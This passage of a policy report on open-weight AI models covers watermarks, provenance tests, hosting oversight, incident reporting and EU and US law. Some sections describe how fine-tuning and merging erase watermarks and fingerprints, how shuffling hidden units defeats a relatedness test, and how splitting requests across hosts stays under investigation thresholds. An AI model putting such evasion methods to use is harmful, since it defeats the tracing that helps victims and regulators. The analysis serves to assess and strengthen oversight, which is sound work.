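One objection to these access restrictions is that they favour large companies. Moonshot's experience supports this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a developer with few chips use other companies' computing capacity. Such a developer loses potential users every week it keeps a model on its own overloaded servers, while a company with plenty of chips can wait and collect the revenue. Similarly, when users are vetted, a well-known university can prove its credentials more easily than a student or a small business.

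Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power, and replied that developers could hand decisions about access to someone else or that governments could regulate them. This would make the decisions fairer, but somebody would still have to pay for the servers and the vetting. Özcan and colleagues expect developers who believe in openness to bear these costs. They suggest that these developers also help people use existing open models, so that fewer people are left without a model before a newer one is fully released.

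Another objection is that testers miss rare uses. If one user in 10,000 would use a model for something dangerous, a group of 100 ordinary testers has about a 1% chance of including one. A public service with a million users would have around 100, but the developer would still have to find them in the logs, and people planning something serious may avoid the service until they can run the model privately. Specialist testers can partly compensate by imitating such people, but only for the kinds of misuse they think of.

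Leaks are the most serious problem for gated downloads. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, whether carelessly or on purpose. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%, and with 200 it is 87%. Stable Diffusion's weights, for example, leaked before Stability AI's planned release. A leak can also do more damage than a planned release, because it may happen before the developer has finished its tests or warned anyone who needs to prepare. A developer should therefore finish its tampering tests before the first gated download, and share only weights it is prepared to see on the open internet.

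## Tracing and monitoring models after release

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't recall the copies but can still try to trace them. Someone investigating a harmful chatbot, for example, needs different tools to find out what model it runs on, who is running it and what harm it has done.

| Question | Main tools | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What model is this? | Watermarks, tests of whether two models are related, family trees | Anyone with the weights, or sometimes just enough of the model's output |
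| Who is running it? | Customer checks, account records | Model repositories, hosting companies, compute providers |
| What harm has it done? | Incident reports, flaw disclosure, outside testing | Victims, users, hosts, researchers |

The first question is hard to answer because people keep poor records. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders can choose to name the model theirs came from, but nobody verifies what they enter. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of models had no information about their parentage. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one critical field missing or wrong. A model can also be several modifications removed from the original. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*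 (2025), 7% of downloads go to models that have been through at least two rounds of modification.

### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In a common scheme called KGW, a secret key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software that picks each token slightly favours the green ones. The detector has the key, so it can count the green tokens and calculate how far the count is from chance:

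$$z = \frac{g - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here n is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is a quarter, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green ones. A count of 80 gives a z of about 4.9, which ordinary text would almost never reach.

Someone who runs a model privately can leave out the software that favours green tokens, so the developer of an open-weight model has to put the pattern into the weights. The developer can train the model to imitate a watermarked version of itself until it favours green tokens without that software. Another method, GaussMark, adds a little secret random noise to some of the weights and later checks whether a text fits that noise.

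Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive common modifications to open-weight models. They watermarked Llama 2 7B, modified it, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each modified version. The table shows the share of texts the detector caught, with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. KTH is another watermarking scheme that they trained into the weights, as they did with KGW.

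| Change to the model | KGW | KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits (storing each weight less precisely) | 98–99% | 77–78% | 95–97% |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 98–100% | 76–89% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 10% | 29% |
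| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 12% | 66% |

The watermarks in this study mostly survived quantization and pruning, although Casper and colleagues cite it when they list both among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable. Merging and fine-tuning made the watermarks hard to detect. A detection rate of 9% means little when the detector also flags 5% of unmarked texts. None of these changes was an attack, and someone who fine-tunes a model on web text may destroy its watermark without knowing it had one.

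More training on watermarked text helps the watermark last through later fine-tuning. In a trial with the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues used about 9 billion tokens to train in the watermark, instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on general text, the detector caught 63% of outputs, up from 47%, at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. They warn that doing this for a large model would be expensive.

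Watermarks now look easier to protect against merging than against fine-tuning. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that simulates a merge with the original model at every training step and adjusts the weights so that the merged version keeps the watermark. With one popular merging method, this raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points. Protection against merging matters because Hugging Face has more than 40,000 merged models. But fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject of the fine-tuning, and to between 28% and 40% on other subjects.

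A developer can also plant a fingerprint, which is a secret prompt that makes the model and its descendants give a telltale answer. *KinGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning completely erased one older fingerprint, and that merging quickly erased two. Its own method, which tests for a body of planted knowledge rather than one fixed reply, still worked nearly 100% of the time after merging. So far this is the inventors' own result, and tamper resistance has often proved weaker than claimed when outsiders repeated the tests.

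Even a watermark that nothing can remove identifies only the model. A scam email with gpt-oss's watermark could have come from anyone who downloaded gpt-oss.

### Testing whether two models are related

Other methods need no preparation by the developer, because fine-tuning leaves most of a model's structure in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that shuffling a model's hidden units, the small components inside each layer, along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason for the 17th unit of one model to resemble the 17th unit of a model trained separately. But a fine-tuned model keeps its units in the same order as the model it was made from.

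The basic test works like this:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, unit by unit.
2. Make many copies of the first model with the units shuffled at random.
3. Measure how similar each shuffled copy is to the second model.
4. Count how many of the copies match the second model at least as well as the unshuffled original does.

If there are T copies and k of them match at least as well, the probability of seeing such a close match between unrelated models is:

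$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

If none of 999 copies is a better match, the p-value is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues also found a shortcut that gives much smaller p-values without making the copies. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 models built like Llama 2 and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond its parent's training, more than a third of the number originally used to train Llama 2. They confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B.

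Anyone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches up corresponding units in the two models. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still worked after shuffling and even after whole layers were retrained. Meta had made a smaller model from some of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test could also show which ones.

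Both tests need the weights of both models. If the suspect model is a chatbot on a website, an investigator can see only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that sends two models the same prompts, measures how often they choose the same next token, and checks whether they agree more than unrelated models do. The comparison is difficult because models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

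Their own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Language models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. The developer takes a sample of its training texts, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and checks whether texts used later in training tend to get higher probabilities. If the developer shuffled its data, as is common, an unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models tested, the probability of getting such a result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

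A version of the test works on text alone, such as a suspected bot's posts. It needs a few hundred tokens if the developer can repeat the last part of the model's training with the data in different orders, and several hundred thousand if not. Either way, the tester needs the training data in its original order. Most developers keep that secret, so they would have to run the test themselves or share the data with someone they trust.

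None of the tests based on weights can detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues define such a pair as independent. Casper and colleagues think Kuditipudi and colleagues' approach might help because it doesn't depend on shared weights, but this hasn't been shown.

### Rebuilding family trees

A repository may want to know how thousands of models are related. Horwitz and colleagues found that this can be partly recovered from the models' weights. The closer two models are in a family, the smaller the distance between their weights tends to be, but distance does not show which model came first. Their method infers the order from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. Kurtosis usually falls as a model specialises, so the method treats the model with the higher kurtosis as the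 parent. An algorithm then looks for the family tree that best fits both the distances and the inferred order of parent and child.

The method was tested on sets of 105 image-recognition models, with five families in each set. It identified between 83% and 100% of the parent-child links correctly, depending on how the models had been fine-tuned. It also reconstructed the family tree of five Stable Diffusion versions with one mistake. But it assumed that every model had a single parent, which isn't true of merged models, and it had to be given the number of families in advance.

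*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this for every public model. Checking every pair among 2.9 million repositories would take about 4.2 trillion comparisons. Comparing each new upload with a short list of well-known ancestors is much easier, and Bin Adil and Aamir have built a free tool that does so. It reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 base models. A scan takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer, so three computers could check 2,000 uploads a day.

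The tool can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were combined to make a merged model. The maker of one merged model had published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, the tool needs a list of candidate parents, and its estimates can be misleading if a real parent isn't on the list.

In its main test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that these numbers are small and that someone could hide a model's origins by retraining it substantially. Heavy further training may also hide them unintentionally. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that some existing fingerprints largely reflect the data a model was trained on, and fail when a descendant is trained on very different data, such as computer code.

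### False alarms

Suppose that a repository receives 2,000 uploads a day and 1% of them, or 20, derive from a restricted model. It scans everything with a test that catches 95% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day the test finds 19 of the 20 derived models. It also flags about 20 of the 1,980 innocent ones, so slightly more than half of the flags are wrong. In general, if π is the share of derived models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model really is derived is:

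$$P = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

In this example P is 49%, so about half of the flags would be wrong. Over a year the repository would wrongly flag about 7,200 uploads, many of them from hobbyists without a lawyer. Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would raise P to about 90%, which would do far more good than catching the one derived model in twenty that the test misses.

The same test is much more useful in an investigation. If other evidence already makes it 50% likely that a company copied a model, a positive result raises the probability to 99%. Repositories could therefore use a cheap test to decide which models to examine more closely, and a different test or a person to decide whether to act. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 18 correct flags a day and one false flag every five days. This assumes that the two tests don't make the same mistakes, but they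 may well do so if both examine the same weights.

No published tool has been shown to have a false-alarm rate low enough for automatic enforcement. Zero errors in 107 comparisons is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%. At 2.8%, there would be about 55 false flags a day in this example.

Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so theirs gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. They had in mind a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that a model from the Chinese company Huawei was derived from one of Alibaba's. The two models scored 0.927 on one measure of similarity, on which unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim, the analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun it.

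A correct match doesn't prove wrongdoing either, because most open licences allow people to modify a model. The repository's operators still have to check the licence and what the new model does.

### Who can run what

How hard it is to find out who is running a model depends first on how many people could run it, which depends mostly on how much memory it needs. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, 140 times as much as those of a model with 20 billion.

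| Parameters | Example | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | The smaller gpt-oss, roughly | 10 GB | A good laptop |
| 117 billion | The larger gpt-oss | 58 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| 284 billion | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 GB | Two such chips |
| 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 GB | At least ten |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | At least eighteen |

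These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the conversation it is working on. Newer chips hold more, so five with 288 gigabytes each would be enough for Kimi K3's weights.

Someone willing to wait could use much less hardware. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits, and a computer could in principle read these from an ordinary solid-state drive as needed. At 7 gigabytes a second, that takes about seven seconds per token. A 1,000-token answer would take about two hours, and a cyberattack that needed a million tokens would take nearly three months. Keeping the most-used weights in memory would speed this up, but probably not enough for serious work as an agent. The largest models can therefore be run privately, but their size pushes most people who want to use them quickly towards rented hardware or a hosting company, and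 these businesses can see who is paying.

For a 20-billion-parameter model, there may be no such business. After the download, the owner of a laptop needs nobody's permission or help.

### Repositories, hosts and compute providers

*Model repositories* control the easiest way to get a model. They can remove files, close accounts, and ask for more information before accepting an upload. Hugging Face also lets developers require people to request access to a model. But removal depends on finding the right files, and repositories already struggle to find models that break their content rules.

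Exact copies are the easiest to catch. A repository can calculate a cryptographic hash of a banned file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and refuse uploads with the same hash. Changing a single weight defeats this check. Tests of relatedness can recognise altered copies, including many quantized ones. The UK AI Security Institute compares such techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle to adoption is building them into the platforms that distribute models, which seems right because a scan takes two minutes. A platform could start by checking each model's weights against the parent model its uploader names and asking about any mismatch, which is much less drastic than deleting the model.

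Someone whose model Hugging Face rejects can still publish it on another site or a file-sharing network. Fewer people will find it there, which reduces the danger somewhat if the main risk is misuse by large numbers of casual users. But the rejection won't stop a determined group that knows what it is looking for.

*Hosting companies* have much more control, because they see the requests and set their own terms. NVIDIA, for instance, offers a trial of Kimi K3 under its own terms of service. But a model with several hosts is harder to monitor. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents in biology, used GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that passed the requests to five different companies.

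If each host investigates a customer after ten suspicious requests, a customer who sends 30 through a routing service might send only six to each of five hosts, and none of them would investigate. The routing service could see all 30, so it may be the best place to look for patterns. Alternatively, the hosts could share warnings. They could also share lists of banned customers, who can otherwise move to another host in minutes, but a single careless host can undo much of the others' work.

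*Compute providers* may not know what runs on the chips they rent out, but they do know who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Three ordinary eight-chip servers are enough to run Kimi K3 and cost $48 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. That price won't deter many criminals, but having to prove their identity might. US rules on remote access to advanced chips also rely on providers knowing their customers.

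The threshold is hard to set. A rule that applied to anyone renting 16 or more chips at once would cover most serious private use of Kimi K3 and very few hobbyists, but it would miss the larger gpt-oss model, which runs on a single chip. A rule that applied to single chips would require identity checks on huge numbers of students, researchers and small companies, most of whom rent chips for other purposes. Even at the higher threshold, the provider would know that a customer had enough memory to run Kimi K3, but not whether the customer was running it.

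### Customer checks

"Know your customer" checks range from confirming a payment card to asking an organisation to prove that it does security research. The UK AI Security Institute says these checks help a company monitor how people use its system and let it give some people more access than others. The strictest checks so far are on closed models, such as the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their best hacking models. A company that hosts open-weight models could require the same checks, but its customers can get those models elsewhere without them.

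A shared standard for hosts would reduce that problem. It would probably work best for the largest models, because few companies can serve them and customers can't easily run them at home, but it would do little for small ones. The checks also become less useful as hardware improves and models of a given ability get smaller, so a standard based only on today's biggest models would need regular revision.

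Identity checks have limits even when every host carries them out. Criminals use stolen accounts and front companies, and a real name doesn't reveal what a customer plans to do. The checks may help most after a model has been misused. If a victim's evidence leads to a host, the host's records can lead to a person, which a watermark can't do.

### Finding out what harm a model has done

The developer of an open-weight model learns about harm mostly when somebody else reports it. A useful incident report would include:

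- what happened, and how serious it was;
- which model was involved, ideally with the hash of its weights, and any known modifications;
- whether it ran privately or on a host, and which one;
- what other software it was connected to, since an agent with access to a company's network can do more damage than a chatbot; and
- how confident the reporter is that the model made a difference.

Victims often can't provide most of this information. A person who loses money to a scam may not know that a model wrote the messages, let alone which one. People who misuse a model on purpose won't report themselves. Incident reporting therefore reveals accidents better than crimes, and reveals what happens on hosted services, where there are logs, better than what happens on private machines.

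The reports are also hard to interpret. Ten incidents among 10,000 users would be alarming, while ten among 10 million might not be, but the developer of an open-weight model rarely knows how many people use it. A rise in reports could mean that the model is doing more harm, that more people are using it, or that more people have heard of the reporting scheme. Reports are still valuable for finding kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for. But a low number of reports doesn't show that a model is safe, because people may not be able to tell which model was involved.

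Flaw disclosure starts earlier, when someone finds a weakness before it hurts anyone. In ordinary software, the finder usually tells the developer privately, waits for a repair and then publishes the details. This assumes users will install the repair. With an open-weight model, the developer has to reach the hosts and everyone who has built another model on the old weights. If a flaw turns up in a base model, a repository can use the model's family tree to identify its descendants and warn their maintainers, most of whom would want to know.

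How much detail to publish about a flaw depends on the flaw. If a model gives dangerous medical advice or contains a backdoor, users need enough detail to protect themselves. If the flaw is a new jailbreak, keeping it secret helps less than it would for a closed service, because anyone with the weights can already remove the refusals. But the same jailbreak may work on hosted copies, so it makes sense to give hosts a few weeks to update their filters before publishing it.

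### Protection for outside testers

Developers see little of what happens after release, so they depend on outsiders to find problems. Casper and colleagues note that many open-weight developers want researchers to use their models and join programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Yet some major developers are inconsistent about offering a safe harbour (a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers), and some use licence terms or technical obstacles that discourage such testing.

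Researchers may need permission to test an open-weight model even on their own computers, because a realistic test often means removing the model's safeguards and asking it for help with something dangerous, which a use policy is likely to forbid. A researcher at a large university may have lawyers to argue that the policy doesn't apply, but a student or an independent tester may decide not to publish the results or not to run the test.

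A developer's promise of safe harbour also binds only that developer. Someone who tests Kimi K3 on another company's servers must also follow the host's terms, and the host's automated monitoring can't easily distinguish a safety test from an attack. Hosts would need to offer their own safe harbours, perhaps with a way to register tests in advance.

A safe harbour would protect testers from the company's lawsuits and account bans if they meet conditions such as testing only on their own accounts, reporting serious flaws promptly and not harming anybody. These conditions can largely address the usual objection that criminals will claim to be researchers, and criminal law would still apply. The case for a safe harbour is especially strong for open-weight models, because threatening testers with legal action does almost nothing to stop malicious users, whom the developer can't see anyway.

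### Privacy and surveillance

Privacy is one of the main reasons people choose open weights, and any system that made private use visible to developers would take that privacy away. But monitoring methods differ in how much they intrude. Scanning models on a public repository involves only files that somebody chose to publish. Checking the identity of people who rent large numbers of chips affects relatively few customers and doesn't require reading their data. Logging every request to a hosted model affects everyone who uses it, and the logs, which can leak, may contain medical questions, business secrets and private confessions. A host could reduce the risk by deleting ordinary logs after a short time and keeping only those that its filters flag, but it would then miss some patterns that show up only over months.

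Watermarks seem harmless by comparison, because every copy of an open-weight model normally has the same one, so it can't identify an individual user. Giving each recipient of a gated download a slightly different watermark would help developers trace leaks. That is a good reason to do it for 20 vetted laboratories, but doing it for millions of ordinary users would make it possible to link anonymous writing to a particular download.

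Tests that work on text alone raise a similar worry. Kuditipudi and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants to know whether a social media account is a bot running on its model. The same test could help a government learn that a dissident uses a certain model to translate or polish anonymous posts. The result wouldn't reveal the dissident's name, but combined with a list of people who had downloaded or rented that model, it might narrow the search considerably.

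Keeping records of models, their users and what those users write in one place puts privacy at risk. A repository can trace models without knowing who uses them, and a compute provider can verify its customers without reading what they write. Investigators with a court order can still connect the two sets of records after a serious crime. If the records are kept apart, nobody will notice some misuse until it has done harm. That is probably an acceptable tradeoff for privacy when the misuse is a scam or another common crime. It clearly isn't for a biological weapon, but monitoring is a poor defence against that anyway, because a capable group can work on a private machine that no host or provider can monitor.

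## Legal duties of developers and of those who modify models

Suppose investigators manage to trace a fraudulent chatbot and find that a Chinese company trained the model, a hobbyist in Germany removed its refusals, an American company hosted the result, and a customer in Spain used it to cheat pensioners. The customer has committed fraud, but it is much less clear what the other three are liable for.

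Regulatory duties, such as testing a model, publishing documents and reporting incidents, apply before anyone is hurt. A regulator can fine a developer for neglecting them even if the model never does any damage. Liability lets an injured person claim compensation afterwards, sometimes from a company that had met every regulator's requirements. Most of the recent law on frontier models creates regulatory duties and leaves liability to older rules.

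### Who counts as the provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under their own name, even for free. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository is still the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't take on the provider's duties just by hosting a model.

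Developers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU. They can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU in their terms. Anyone who then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead, and would have to document training they took no part in.

A company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model may also be the provider of an AI "system", which is subject to separate rules. The Commission supervises the model, while national authorities usually supervise the chatbot if a different company made it. In the example above, the Chinese developer and the American host might therefore answer to different regulators, and the hobbyist might answer to none.

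The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

### The open-source exemption and how a model loses it

The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters takes roughly that much computing. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

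Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other companies, or appoint a representative. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, because publishing weights reveals little about that data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a further agreement above a certain number of users.

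This is easier to satisfy than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a data recipe. Developers can also take some precautions without losing the exemption. The European Commission lets them verify users' identities, as long as they don't discriminate, for example by country of origin. Licences may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety if the restrictions are proportionate.

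The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which under the Act depends on whether its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. They are presumed to match if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold, which may be before training starts, since companies plan their computing in advance. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the amount of training computation suggests, but it can't avoid the classification by citing the model's safeguards. This rule is sensible for open-weight models, whose safeguards may not last. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

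Providers of such models must test them (including adversarially), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and the duty to keep assessing risks covers the model's whole life, including private use that the provider can't see.

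The presumption can also miss important models. Assuming each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train the larger gpt-oss model come to about 3×10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the threshold. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to do a worst-case study of this model, although the published study of it is the most thorough for any open-weight model. The total would be higher if OpenAI also used a lot of computing to generate private training data, which counts towards the threshold, and the duty might then have applied.

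### What the Code of Practice asks of open-weight developers

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the models.

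This is realistic, but tampering removes the safeguards that a developer adds before release, and warnings help only people who want to use the model responsibly. The Code would offer more protection if regulators read "safeguards before release" to include testing models for resistance to tampering and withholding the weights when the results are bad.

The Commission will mainly check whether providers that sign the Code follow it, and may reduce fines for those that do. Providers that don't sign have to show in other ways that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions and requests for access to their models.

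### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

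The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. The Commission can ask for a model's weights and for the same access as the provider's own employees, and can make the provider switch off logs that would record the Commission's tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, so a model's dangerous abilities are not enough by themselves.

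For open-weight models, the power to block a release is far more useful than the power to order a recall, because a recall can't reach downloaded copies. Developers must notify the Commission early, so it should know which models to watch, and it has more time to act if a model is offered as a hosted service before its weights are published. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available only as a hosted service for twelve days that autumn, when those powers were in force and the Commission could have intervened if it had grounds to.

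### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus law. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Cooley confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's enforcement powers. The main change for these models is that the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity across the EU. It can only assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result.

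A new ban on sexual deepfakes may matter more to open-weight developers. Since 2 December 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has prohibited systems intended to create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits systems made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. What the provider must do when people get around the safeguards depends partly on how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

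The regulation doesn't define a significant modification. If courts judge significance by the effort involved, ten minutes of fine-tuning may not qualify, and a developer whose safeguards can be removed that easily could be breaking the law. If they judge it by the effect on the model, almost any successful removal would qualify, and the developer would not be liable. The first reading would create something close to a legal standard of tamper resistance, although only for this kind of harm.

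### The one-third rule

In the European Commission's view, people who modify a model should become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token:

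$$C \approx 6ND$$

N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and assume that its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times 10^{11} \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 3 \times 10^{25}$$

The model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and a modifier becomes a provider after using more than 10²⁵ operations. Most modifications come nowhere near this:

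| Further training | Operations | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 6×10¹⁸ | 1.7 million times below |
| 305 million tokens, the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.8×10²⁰ | 55,000 times below |
| 1 trillion tokens | 6×10²³ | 17 times below |
| 16.7 trillion tokens | 10²⁵ | On the line |

If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This is lower than the threshold in the example, but still more than 500,000 times the computing used for the smallest modification in the table.

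A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the duties for that category. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The rule may also imply that the original provider should cover smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, in its own risk assessment. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly on the ground that the provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, which suggests that it can foresee the effects of smaller ones. On that reading, a developer that releases a systemic-risk model without any tampering tests would struggle to show that it had assessed the risks properly.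 The guidelines don't state this explicitly, so a provider could dispute it in court.

### Whether compute is the right measure

Compute is a useful measure because companies can estimate it before they start, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since the same fine-tuning takes more operations on a bigger model. And because the threshold is high, the thousands of people who adapt models for a business or a hobby don't need to get legal advice first.

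The threshold reflects reasonably well how much a modifier might have added to a model, but poorly what they removed. Someone who removes the refusals from a dangerous model and gives it to a million people has no duties under the rule, while a company that trains the same model on 17 trillion tokens of harmless text does. The Llama 2 descendant mentioned earlier, trained on 750 billion further tokens, would have exceeded the threshold, though nothing suggests that it was dangerous.

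Another gap is that ten people could each add a tenth of the original computing, one after another, and double the total without any of them passing the one-third threshold. Distillation can also transfer much of a large model's ability to a smaller one, but the Commission doesn't count the computing that trained the larger model. When models are merged, however, the Commission does add their computing together. Two models that took 6×10²⁴ operations each are both below the threshold for systemic risk, but a merged version counts as 1.2×10²⁵ and is above it, even if someone merged them on a home computer.

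A second test could cover anyone who deliberately removes safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result. It would spare businesses that damage safeguards by accident, although regulators would have to prove intent and make an exception for safety researchers. The European Commission could perhaps apply this test already, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and a change in systemic risk is part of the underlying test. But its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third line, so anyone who relied on that would have good reason to complain if the Commission applied the second test to them.

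### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 only California's law is in force of the two. The two laws now match closely, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original New York bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026.

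| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The same threshold |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same threshold |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same, and they also file disclosures with the state |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
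| Who oversees the law | The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules |

California law requires a developer's framework to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and its report on a new model to include the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers face penalties for making false statements or failing to follow their published framework, but they can choose much of what goes into it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

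SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deploying a model includes letting other people modify or copy it, so a developer has to publish the report by the time it releases the weights. But the developer doesn't have to test what the model could do after tampering, and the state can't block the release.

SB 53 requires developers to publish another report when they release a substantially modified version of their own model. It rarely applies to anyone else who modifies a model, because it covers only developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The hobbyist in Germany would have no duties under it, even if they lived in California.

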